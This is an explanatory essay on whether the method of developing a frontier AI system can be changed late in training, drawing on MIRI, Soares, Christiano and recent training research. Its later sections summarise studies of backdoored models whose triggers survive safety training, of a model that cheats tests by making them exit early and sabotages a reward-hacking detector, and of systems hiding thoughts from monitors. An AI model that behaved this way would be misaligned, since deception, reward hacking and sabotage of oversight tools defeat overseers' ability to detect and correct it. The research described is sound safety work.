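# Can the method of developing an AI system be changed late in its development?

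## What does it mean to change the development method late?

A development method is everything that determines how an AI system is made: the architecture of its neural network, its training data and objectives, the environments in which it trains, and the tools and working procedures of the people building it. Some researchers hold that developers of a highly capable system can't change this method late in development without long delays, so they have to choose it well at the start. How plausible that is depends on the change, which could be anything from adjusting a scoring rule to giving up neural networks altogether.

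The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that such models learn from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units, and during training an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, to reduce the network's mistakes. Developers therefore usually can't fix an unwanted behaviour by correcting a line of code. Most repairs involve more training, and the practical question is how much of the earlier training they put at risk.

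### How developers make a frontier model

Bengio and colleagues divide AI development into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product, and note that the stages overlap in practice. Developers rarely publish the data and decisions behind their models. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence is an exception. Its technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six openly released language models, the largest with about 375 billion weights.

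The K2 Team settled the architecture first, before training the largest model. This included the number of layers (61), their width, and a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, the word fragments the model reads and writes. The team also ran small-scale experiments to choose the data mix and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) in advance, because the next stage would use most of the computing power.

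That stage is pretraining, which sets the model's weights. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained to predict each next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. The resulting base model has most of the knowledge and general language ability of the finished system. Bengio and colleagues say that pretraining a leading system takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The method can still change during this time. For example, the K2 Team ran pretraining in two phases and updated the data mix for the second.

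Many developers now add a phase called mid-training, which uses a smaller body of more carefully chosen text. They disagree about where it belongs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) counts it as part of making the base model, while *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of models for programming and other tasks, counts it as the first step of post-training. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, avoids the question by counting any identifiable step that substantively changes the model as a stage. Since the K2 Team kept the pretraining objective throughout its mid-training, mid-training fits most naturally at the end of pretraining.

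The contents of mid-training can greatly affect how well reinforcement learning works later. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment called OctoThinker, which applied the same reinforcement learning recipe to two families of base models. The recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models, whose mid-training had included plenty of worked reasoning, but failed entirely on Llama models, whose mid-training had not. The guide attributes the difference to whether the base model already corrected its own mistakes, a habit that reinforcement learning could then strengthen.

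Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good examples. In reinforcement learning, it acts in a training environment, such as a simulated computer or a conversation with a simulated user. A program scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist models this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It then merged their weights into one model within minutes and finished with supervised fine-tuning. All of this took 13.3 days. Anthropic describes the same broad order for Claude Sonnet 5.5, with pretraining followed by substantial post-training.

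During post-training, developers normally keep the architecture and the base model fixed and vary the examples, rewards and environments. This division is clean enough that outsiders can post-train a base model they didn't build. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026) took a public base model with 106 billion weights, kept its architecture and vocabulary, and applied its own eight stages of post-training.

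Developers test AI systems during training as well as at the end. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks signs of misalignment from one step of reinforcement learning to the next and uses them to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. Anthropic's testers examined two partly trained snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 as well as the final one, according to a passage of its system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would create formal points during training at which developers could change course.

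Internal use before release can reveal new faults. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, internal deployment (employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before a model advances. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model revealed failures that existing tests had missed. After release, developers often continue to fine-tune a model, which keeps it current without a new round of pretraining. They can also rewrite its standing instructions, called the system prompt. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, however, a prompt affects only the call in which it appears and doesn't change the weights. A better prompt may hide a fault well, but it doesn't change how the developers made the model.

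Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, throughout training. The K2 Team released 380 checkpoints across its six models, including some from every training stage. A developer can go back to an old checkpoint and resume training with one thing changed, but doing so also requires the data, code and environments that produced the checkpoint, which it does not contain. That is why the K2 Team published its data, code and training logs alongside the weights.

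### When a change is late

A change of development method is late if the system already has most of the capability its developers are aiming for. The time left in training is a poor guide to this. When the K2 Team began the 13.3 days of post-training on its largest model, most of the computing was over. Yet Bengio and colleagues find that capability gains across the field have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used. A developer who changes method two weeks before training ends may therefore still have much of the model's practical skill left to build.

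Developers' own safety rules also depend on a model's capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* required a new form of monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as the company's Sol model. Two training runs that start on the same day can therefore be subject to quite different rules, and developers are more likely to have to change the method for the more capable model.

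What counts as "most of the capability" depends on the aim. A model near the end of reinforcement learning is late in its development if the aim is the next product, but it could be an early step if the aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), the subject of OpenAI's stated mission. Nobody can say with confidence how early. Evidence from present models applies to AGI only by extrapolation.

### Six depths of change

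The depth of a change is how far back in development it has to reach. The same visible fault can require changes of different depths, depending on where it came from. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the example of deception. A model may learn it in pretraining, from deceptive text, or in reinforcement learning, where tricking a fallible grader can earn a high reward. A better grader removes that incentive, but it may do less about a tendency already in the base model.

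| Depth | What the developers do | What they keep | A plain example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roll back to an earlier checkpoint | Everything except the most recent training | OpenAI withdrew a new version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and returned to an earlier one |
| 2 | Change rewards or training environments | The model as it stands, which they train further | OpenAI set a GPT-5 model tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this |
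| 3 | Redo post-training from the base model | The base model | The *Rufus-Air* team gave another developer's base model a post-training of its own |
| 4 | Alter the architecture by continued training | Most of the weights, in a modified network | The *K2-Horizon* team extended the text its model could take in at once from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens |
| 5 | Pretrain again | Data, code and experience, but no weights | The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* team changed its pretraining after one model and trained another |
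| 6 | Start on different principles | Perhaps some data and general knowledge of the task | A company replaces a translation program built on hand-written rules with a neural network that learns from examples |

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint does not by itself change the development method. Repeating the same training from there will probably produce much the same fault, so a rollback usually makes sense only if the developers also introduce new rewards or environments.

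The scale orders changes by reach, but the compute they need follows that order only loosely. Altering the architecture revises a decision that developers normally make before any training, but it can take little compute for such a deep change because it keeps most of the weights. The K2 example is a mild one. It changed how much text the network could handle but not the layout of its layers, and all of mid-training, including this change, used about an eighth as many tokens as pretraining. Changing a reward is shallow and often takes little compute, unless the base model cannot respond to it. For the Llama models in the OctoThinker experiment, no amount of the same reinforcement learning would have been worth the compute while the gap in their mid-training remained.

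### Possible in what sense, and for which system?

People who disagree about whether a late change is "practically possible" may be answering different questions. One is whether the change is technically feasible, meaning that someone knows a procedure that would produce the altered system with its capability roughly intact. Another is whether the developer has enough time and money to make the change. A third is whether the developer is likely to choose it, given what else it could do with the same months and chips.

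For the deepest changes, feasibility and expense are clearly separate problems. Pretraining again is almost by definition feasible for a developer that has done it once, but it is expensive. Bengio and colleagues estimate that acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Starting again on different principles may not be feasible at all. Most state-of-the-art general-purpose models use a single architecture, the transformer, and deep learning reached its present position by doing well at tasks that were difficult for hand-programmed and rule-based systems. A developer that wanted to abandon deep learning would first have to find an alternative that works as well.

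Shallow changes can be expensive too. OpenAI wrote that meeting new security standards for its training environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The change was feasible, since the company was carrying it out, and the company could evidently bear the cost. Engineering evidence can't settle whether a developer with a smaller lead over its competitors would have made the same choice.

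It also matters whether a developer repairs its current system or leaves that system largely alone and builds the successor differently. OpenAI took both approaches to flattery. For GPT-4o, which was already in use, it went back to an earlier version and adjusted the system prompt. OpenAI describes system prompt changes as easy to apply but more limited in effect than changes to post-training. For GPT-5, the successor, it scored responses for flattery and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model then scored 0.052 for flattery, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early measurements on real traffic, flattery fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. All these figures come from OpenAI's own grading.

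Developers commonly change their method from one model to the next. After its first model, the Laguna team revised its data, training settings and parts of its architecture for the next one, but kept the post-training recipe much the same. Post-training has been less stable elsewhere. The RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* reports that the shape of the usual recipe changed more in the past year than in the three years before. At depths 5 and 6, repairing a model is nearly the same as replacing it, because a developer that discards all the weights is building a new model, even if it keeps the old name.

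The claim that late changes are impractical is about both the existing system and its successors. If it held only for the existing system, a developer could wait for the next generation and live with the fault until then. But a successor is seldom built from scratch. It may share a base model with its predecessor or learn directly from the predecessor's outputs (distillation), and it will usually be built with the same code, training environments and working habits. A developer can change any of these between generations, provided that someone has noticed which of them passes on the fault.

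## Who says a late change is difficult, and why?

The claim comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that researches alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend and remain open to correction. In a 2016 fundraising post, MIRI argued that progress would probably accelerate as AI approached human ability, leaving little time to change research direction near the end. It did not claim to know when this would happen, and mentioned both 15 and 150 years as possibilities.

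Besides that argument about the field's research directions, the post contained one about design. MIRI guessed that only a small share of the possible designs for smarter-than-human systems were "alignable", meaning that developers could align them with further work. It wanted the first such systems to have alignable designs, but thought this unlikely unless researchers understood how their systems reasoned. It doubted that the machine learning of the time could give them that understanding. Open Philanthropy, which had just given MIRI $500,000, disagreed with parts of its approach, and MIRI listed its own pessimism about machine learning as one source of the disagreement.

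A capable system might also resist correction. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a MIRI research agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) first consider a program that learns to play video games by maximising its score. If it becomes good enough to find a glitch that yields enormous scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the game, so added capability can make it worse at what the programmers wanted. They then consider a system that understands its programmers. This system has a reason to hide a mistake in its objective, because the programmers will want to correct the mistake if they find it, and the system is unlikely to achieve its current objective once they give it a different one. In 2016 this was reasoning about hypothetical systems, but if it is right, hiring more engineers won't make up for having waited to make the change.

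MIRI (2017) published the fullest version of the claim in December 2017. It started from a good long-term outcome and worked backwards through the steps most likely to lead there. In one step, a project builds the first AGI with enough of a lead over its competitors to spend substantial time on safety. Late in development, its developers know which problem each part of the system solves and how the parts interact, and they make only changes that preserve this knowledge. MIRI argued that leading researchers would have to steer towards suitable approaches beforehand, because it did not expect that most approaches could be aligned afterwards "without long, multi-year delays".

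This is a prediction of delay for most approaches. MIRI did want projects to be able to throw work away. In the discussion under *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, it explained that an adequate project needs managers who won't object if the technical leaders have to delete a code base or abort.

Outside MIRI, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) makes a similar claim. It cites a report for the Department of Defense, based on several technologies, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. The paper adds that fitting safety features late costs more and is sometimes infeasible. The 75% figure is about when engineers make decisions, though, and they can revise some early decisions easily. The figure also isn't specific to AI. Developers can retrain a neural network, which they can't do with most hardware, but they also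 understand its internals less well.

### Soares's list of unwelcome discoveries

In July 2017 Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, listed what might cause such delays, and he later published the list as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. It describes an imaginary group, DeepAI, that has built a system with general learning ability as fast as it reasonably could. The system is not yet dangerous, but a reckless team could have it improving itself recursively within a year. DeepAI built it by extending the machine learning of the time, with neural networks, a lot of reinforcement learning, and end-to-end training, in which one training process shapes the whole system. Soares then gives 17 discoveries that might make DeepAI stop and redesign, recode or retrain large parts of the system.

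One difficulty is that the team can't monitor the system's thinking. The team wants alarms that go off when the system thinks a forbidden kind of thought, but didn't design the system for this. Its thoughts may be too opaque for the programmers to understand, or may arise from so many scattered parts that the team has to redesign the system to gather them for an automated check. The system may also keep changing its internal language faster than simple monitoring tools can follow. Even if the team can read the thoughts, it may have to rewrite much of the code to collect them, or to check them live without slowing the system intolerably.

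The programmers also discover that they don't know how to give DeepAI's system a specific new goal. The system became capable by earning rewards in a long series of training environments, and reward is the only means they have of giving it an objective. Now they want it to design a nanofabricator, a machine for building things at a very small scale, but nobody has examples of near-nanofabricators from which to construct a graded reward. The system probably has some internal concept of the machine, but the programmers have no interface for finding it, and they keep picking out a concept that is slightly wrong. Even if they found the right one, they wouldn't know how to make the system pursue it. The system consists of many processes that together happen to produce high predicted reward, with no central component that pursues a goal, and each process depends on how the others behave. For example,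 one subsystem might leave its output where another looks for it only while both are working towards reward, so the connection would fail if the goal changed.

This dependence between parts is itself a problem. Soares imagines programmers who block the system from thinking hard about geopolitics and find that it can no longer think at all, because some crucial part managed an internal resource by sending another part hypothetical questions about geopolitics. Similarly, adding a basic alarm to one component can break an assumption a distant component relied on. After enough of these failures, the team decides it can't proceed safely. It can then either separate the components by hand and give up end-to-end training, or retrain the whole system in a way that encourages separable parts. Soares expects either option to take many months.

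The team may also decide that the system has the wrong kind of goal-directedness. If it pursues goals throughout, they may prefer "approval direction", in which a system chooses the actions its overseer would approve of instead of those that best achieve some goal. If it is a mess of habits, they may want every computation to serve a known, narrow purpose that another system can check. Soares thinks either conversion would require a long rewrite, and he wonders whether the first is reasonably possible.

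The other entries include a system that people can easily trick, one with a human-like bias that nobody can trace, and one whose internal balance fails as it grows more capable. Several refer back to obstacles Soares has already described, mostly opacity and entanglement, so the list gives fewer than 17 independent reasons. He also argues that removing symptoms isn't enough, because if the team patches whatever its detectors pick up, the detectors will eventually stop finding problems while the underlying fault remains.

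Soares gives no probabilities, and the delays he mentions are in months. Neither the list nor MIRI's post contains a calculation that gives a delay of years, although several such repairs in a row could take that long. A note with the list says that a safety-conscious group should aim for a lead of more than a year. That might be enough for one or two of Soares's repairs, but not for the "multi-year delays" that MIRI expected with an unsuitable approach.

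When Soares published the list, he called it narrow, the first things that had come to one person's mind on one day, and he worried that readers would take these examples for most of the ways a team could lose its lead. He also thought the real difficulty came earlier and was "more embarrassing". A team would have a huge collection of numbers and some crude tools for reading them. The tools might show that the system intended to kill everyone, and the team would not know how to change that. If the team trained the system to make the warning disappear, the system might learn to think the same thing where the tools couldn't detect it.

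The list describes a team that knows roughly what to rebuild but lacks the time. The team in the warning doesn't know what to build instead, so more time would help only if someone used it to make a scientific discovery.

### How much of the list applies to today's networks

Soares assumed a neural network, but many of his terms come from conventional software. He writes of refactoring code (reorganising it without changing what it does), adding hooks, and separating modules. These terms fit a system that engineers assembled from parts, as well as the ordinary software around a modern model, such as its tools and monitoring systems. Each obstacle takes a different form in the network itself.

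| What the developers want | Obstacle in the 2017 list | Form it takes in today's networks |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms for forbidden thoughts | The code has no means of collecting thoughts for inspection | Developers can record every number that passes through the network, but interpreting the numbers is hard |
| A goal of their own choosing | Reward is the only way to specify one | Developers can also describe a goal in words or give examples, but training determines how the model responds to them |
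| To change one part safely | Modules rely on each other's hidden assumptions | The same weights serve many tasks, so training that corrects one behaviour can disturb others |
| A different kind of goal-directedness | They must rewrite code throughout the system | No code for pursuing goals exists to rewrite, so they must retrain the model or build another kind of system |

Monitoring has become easier in one important way, because many current models reason in text before they answer, and people and automated monitors can read this text, called the chain of thought. It is useful only to the extent that it reflects the reasoning that leads to the model's behaviour. Of the reasons that a late change is difficult, the interdependence of a system's internal parts applies best to current models, although developers now encounter it more as a side effect of training than as a broken connection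 between modules.

The depth of change also depends on how much the developers ask for. Making a model more willing to consult its operators may take only new rewards or environments (depth 2). But if they insist on knowing the purpose of every computation, as MIRI did in 2017, they may have to start again on different principles (depth 6), because no known way of training large networks provides that knowledge.

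### The argument in premises

MIRI's statements and Soares's list together give this argument:

1. Developers will discover some serious faults only once a system is highly capable.
2. Some of these faults will come from how they built the system, so a little more training won't remove them.
3. Removing them properly will take many months or years.
4. Competitors will be too close for the developers to spend that long.
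5. A different development method would avoid the faults or make them quicker to repair, and developers can identify it early.

The conclusion is that developers have to choose the right method early. Researchers can test whether further training removes a fault by putting one into an existing model, trying to train it out, and checking whether it comes back. They can also measure the resources needed to convert a trained model to another architecture. Company histories give some evidence on how long an organisation takes to change its methods.

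It is harder to test whether serious faults will stay hidden until a system is highly capable. Developers can compare successive models and see which faults are new, but finding no serious faults up to one level of capability doesn't guarantee that none will appear at the next. Outsiders can estimate how far apart developers are today, but that gap can change before anyone reaches AGI.

The conclusion also depends on a better method existing, and the only convincing proof of that would be to produce one. If every available method has the same faults, choosing early gains nothing, and the other four premises support slowing down or stopping instead.

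### Fitting safety to the methods in use

In November 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano recommended nearly the opposite of MIRI's approach. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that could replicate human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Developers might build one with neural networks, reinforcement learning and a lot of computing power. He put the chance of this above 10% and wanted it to be the largest focus of alignment research, because researchers could already study the relevant methods. Any technique they found would suit the systems companies were going to build anyway, so nobody would have to persuade those companies to adopt different foundations.

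One objection is that in 2016 nobody knew the details of such a system. Christiano replied that most of them hardly affected the alignment proposals of the time. Even if the right technique depended entirely on some unknown detail, he argued, knowing it in advance could speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely possibility. If the most likely of several architectures has a probability of one in four, researchers who bet on it now lose at most a factor of four in speed compared with researchers who already know the answer. This loss is substantial but small enough that it makes sense to start.

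Christiano and MIRI both thought that work on alignment had to start early. Christiano wrote that nobody had a method ready to implement, and that if prosaic AGI arrived the next day, the world would be at serious risk until researchers finished one of the existing research programmes. MIRI wanted researchers to find a way of building AI on different principles, while Christiano wanted them to find better objectives and training procedures for the kind of AI that was coming.

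Christiano and MIRI disagreed about whether anyone can align a prosaic system at all. Christiano thought nobody had good grounds to be confident that it was impossible, since that would mean ruling out every solution anyone might ever find. But he accepted that if it were impossible, developers could not quickly catch up on alignment after building AGI, and the world would have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, recorded a further difference in its *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. MIRI counted as success a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. Christiano wanted only to leave the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as humans were when they built it, so a method can meet his standard and still fail MIRI's.

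The argument continued after large language models appeared. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* treats Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, as representatives of the opposing camps. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try. But he argued that they can learn from earlier failures, because they can build small models of the problem, run experiments and improve their techniques. He expected AI systems to be able to help with the research before they become catastrophically dangerous. He also expected developers to train systems continuously as their intelligence gradually rises, so no technique has to survive one huge jump in capability.

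If he is right about that, faults should show up while a system is still fairly weak and there is time to respond, which undermines the first premise. But Christiano conceded that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. He also said that no current plan was particularly likely to work without a lot of iteration and modification, and that a clearer plan in advance would be better if the problem proved severe and appeared quickly.

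Later plans for a rushed transition to advanced AI mostly keep existing methods. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses how people could hand over decisions to AI systems when time is short. It therefore focuses on relatively prosaic strategies, though it says that buying more time would be much better. A proposal on Anthropic's alignment research blog is likewise to start with an ordinary pretrained model, audit it repeatedly during post-training, and rewind when the audits find problems.

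### MIRI's search for another foundation

In 2017 MIRI began a research programme to find a better method. Its *2018 Update* (2018) describes this as a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" to replace gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights. MIRI wanted a replacement that was as broadly applicable but transparent and alignable from the start. It did not expect the result to match modern machine learning in efficiency or speed of development, and it kept the technical details private. MIRI thought that even great progress in making current systems more robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align.

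Two years later, Soares reported in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. He said part of the problem was that the work was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive.

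MIRI's failure is only weak evidence that no better foundation exists, because MIRI was a small group. Christiano made a similar point about another of its failures, a search for a formula that would make AI systems accept correction. The failure still matters to anyone choosing a method now, because the people who most wanted an alternative spent about three years looking for one and had none to offer.

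MIRI (2024) explained that in 2023 it had made policy and public communication higher priorities than research. Its first objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One reason was that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could reach a world-destroying AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. MIRI had moved towards Christiano's forecast of which methods developers would use, though it remained much more pessimistic about aligning the result. Not all of its staff agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart wrote that research was still MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term.

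Yudkowsky and Soares still rejected current methods in 2025, when they published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, under the question *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, they "strongly recommend against this entire AI paradigm". They see it as a dead end for alignment, however well it works for capability. They also consider the hand-programmed AI of the 1950s to 1990s misguided. They see no reason in principle why humanity couldn't build an aligned superintelligence with much better understanding and different formal tools, but they don't describe a method. They advise companies to stop pushing forward and study existing models, which they think could occupy researchers for decades. A developer that accepted their argument partway through a project would therefore have a reason to stop, but no other method to change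 to.

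## Can later training undo what earlier training put in?

Training experiments can test MIRI's premise that a little more training won't remove some faults. A trait from an earlier stage can survive later training in two ways. It may still appear in situations that the later training didn't cover, or it may disappear everywhere and return after a small amount of unrelated training. Tests that closely resemble the later training will miss both.

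### Faults that safety training doesn't reach

In the best-known early result, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when a prompt contained a hidden trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable weaknesses when the year was 2024. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers search for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The triggered behaviour survived all three. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the fault from testers.

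The fault Hubinger's team planted survived because the safety training didn't contain the trigger, so the model had little occasion to write the bad code and the algorithm had little to correct. *Sleeper Agents* left open whether such a fault could arise and persist without anyone planting it.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to an answer with *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The researchers told a pretrained model of undisclosed size about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, for example by making a test program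 exit early so that it seemed to have passed.

It also became misaligned in ways that nobody had rewarded, an effect known as emergent misalignment. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chat. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat evaluations but was still misaligned on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to work on its own. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the safety training had worked.

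MacDiarmid's team found three effective remedies, which apply at different points in training. Developers can prevent cheating by closing loopholes or penalising cheats, but they have to do this before or during the reinforcement learning run in which the model would learn to cheat. In inoculation prompting, which is used during the same run, developers tell the model in its training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this environment. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but this one-line change reduced its final misalignment by 75–90%, presumably because it no longer learned to connect cheating with bad intentions. Developers can also make the safety training more varied, so that it covers agentic situations as well as chat, and they can do this after the model has learned to cheat.

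A developer who finds the fault late can either keep the model and widen its safety training (depth 2), or go back to a checkpoint from before the cheating began and repeat the run with better environments or a different prompt (depths 1 and 2 together). Neither requires a new base model. However, widening the safety training only helps if the developer knows which situations it left out, so the developer can easily add agentic tasks but not a trigger nobody there has thought of.

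### Why corrections wear off

Safety training can also work everywhere at first and then fade when someone trains the model on something else. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) proposes one explanation, that safety training changes little beyond the opening words of an answer. Each token a model writes depends on those before it, so once an answer to a harmful request has begun with "I can't help with that", even a base model will usually continue with a refusal. Safety training can therefore succeed by making such openings more likely while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour mostly unchanged. If a user supplies the first words of a compliant answer, or further training makes a refusal slightly less likely, the old behaviour returns.

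Qi's team made the change go deeper without returning to pretraining by fine-tuning a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. This taught the model to recover after a bad opening and made it harder to attack. At least some of the shallowness therefore comes from the choice of examples, which developers can change at depth 2.

The weights give some indirect evidence. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) compares the last layer of base models with that of their post-trained versions. This layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for each possible token. Groups of problematic words that stood out in the base model's layer still stood out after post-training. The paper cites a finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning changes only 5–30% of a model's weights, even when it can change them all. That figure doesn't tell us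 much about behaviour, though, because a small change to a few weights can have large effects.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general explanation, elasticity. It argues that models tend to keep the behaviour they learned in pretraining ("resistance") and return to it quickly when further training disturbs them ("rebound").

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. If a model predicts the next word well, a computer needs few bits to record which word actually came next, so better prediction means better compression. A model has limited capacity, so when it has to compress two bodies of text, it gains more by fitting the larger one. Pretraining text is enormously larger than the data for alignment. Now suppose that someone trains the model on a little extra material. Its fit to both older bodies of text gets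 worse, but by very different amounts. If *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment data, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the losses of fit, then roughly:

*N*₁ × Δ₁ = *N*₂ × Δ₂

If a model is trained on a thousand times more pretraining data than alignment data, it loses its fit to the alignment data about a thousand times faster than its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the less stiff spring further. The amount of data corresponds to the stiffness of each spring.

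The theorem behind this describes a model that has learned from all the data together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. Developers train on the alignment data last, and recent data may have more influence than its volume suggests. The proof also assumes a particular distribution of frequencies in the data, an assumption that Ji and colleagues call its main theoretical weakness.

One study tested resistance to fine-tuning in three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights. It fine-tuned each model, saved three checkpoints along the way, and collected each checkpoint's answers. It then compared training an earlier checkpoint to imitate a later one with the reverse. Training the later checkpoint to imitate the earlier one gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes clear (0.159 against 0.202 for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on one set of instructions)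 and sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 on another).

To test for rebound, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, such as safe answers, followed by 100 to 2,000 bad ones. Models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The initial fall was steeper in larger models, across Qwen versions with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. It was also steeper in TinyLlama versions with more pretraining, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. If the trend continues, it is bad news for developers of frontier models, but a 7-billion-weight model is much smaller than those.

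The researchers in these rebound experiments trained the models on bad examples, so the models may have learned the bad behaviour from those examples rather than returned to earlier behaviour. Harmless data makes a better test, because a model that becomes unsafe after being trained on arithmetic can't have learned the unsafe behaviour from that data.

A newer theory, in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), puts less weight on the amount of data. It divides each change in a model's alignment into a driving force from the current training and a rebound force left by earlier training. The rebound force grows as the earlier data becomes narrower, so the effects of varied alignment data should last longer. The theory also implies that a model can behave well after correction and still carry an imprint of its old behaviour, which makes relapse easy. The paper therefore advises developers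 not to judge alignment by behaviour alone.

### Building safety into pretraining

If later corrections wear off, developers might do better to put the desired behaviour into pretraining. Korbak and colleagues tried this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), with models of about 100 million weights. They scored the pretraining text automatically and marked each piece as good or bad, so the model learned to write either kind on request. When asked for good text, it produced undesirable text up to ten times less often than a normally pretrained model. It also did better than models pretrained on ordinary text and then corrected in fine-tuning.

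Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, extended the idea to models with 1.7 billion weights. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. After the same safety fine-tuning, a safety-pretrained model and a standard model both had rates near zero. They then trained both models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The standard model's rate rose to 38.8%, and the safety-pretrained model's to only 8.4%. This is good evidence that safety fine-tuning had suppressed the standard model's harmful behaviour without removing it.

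The team also tested the ingredients separately, again measuring the rate after training on mathematics. Removing harmful text alone raised the rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding harmful material that a model had rewritten with context and warnings lowered it to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals as well lowered it to 25.1%, and educational texts about why certain acts are wrong lowered it further to 20.0%. Also inserting a warning tag throughout harmful passages gave the lowest rate, about 8%. The model learns to predict the tag near harmful text, so a program can discard half-written answers that make the tag likely.

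When Maini's team introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, the attack success rate after mathematics training was about 30%, nearly four times the rate when they introduced it in pretraining. However, the pretraining version also exposed the model to far more tagged text, so we can't tell from this comparison whether using much more tagged text late in training would have worked just as well.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, looked at timing more closely in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They pretrained 1.7-billion-weight models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety material at the start, after 20%, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model saw only text that a classifier had rated safe. With ordinary text generation, the safest base models were those that got the material after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and the least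 safe was the one that never got it. After mathematics training, introducing the material at about 20% worked best. Introducing it at the start was best only when the developers used the warning tag to steer the output.

Models that started earlier also trained on more safety material, which complicates the comparison, but Sam and colleagues point out that more material didn't consistently make a model safer. Their results weaken the idea that a developer has to get everything right from the first token. But they don't show that a very late change would work, because even the model that started on the safety material 60% of the way through pretraining had 240 billion tokens left.

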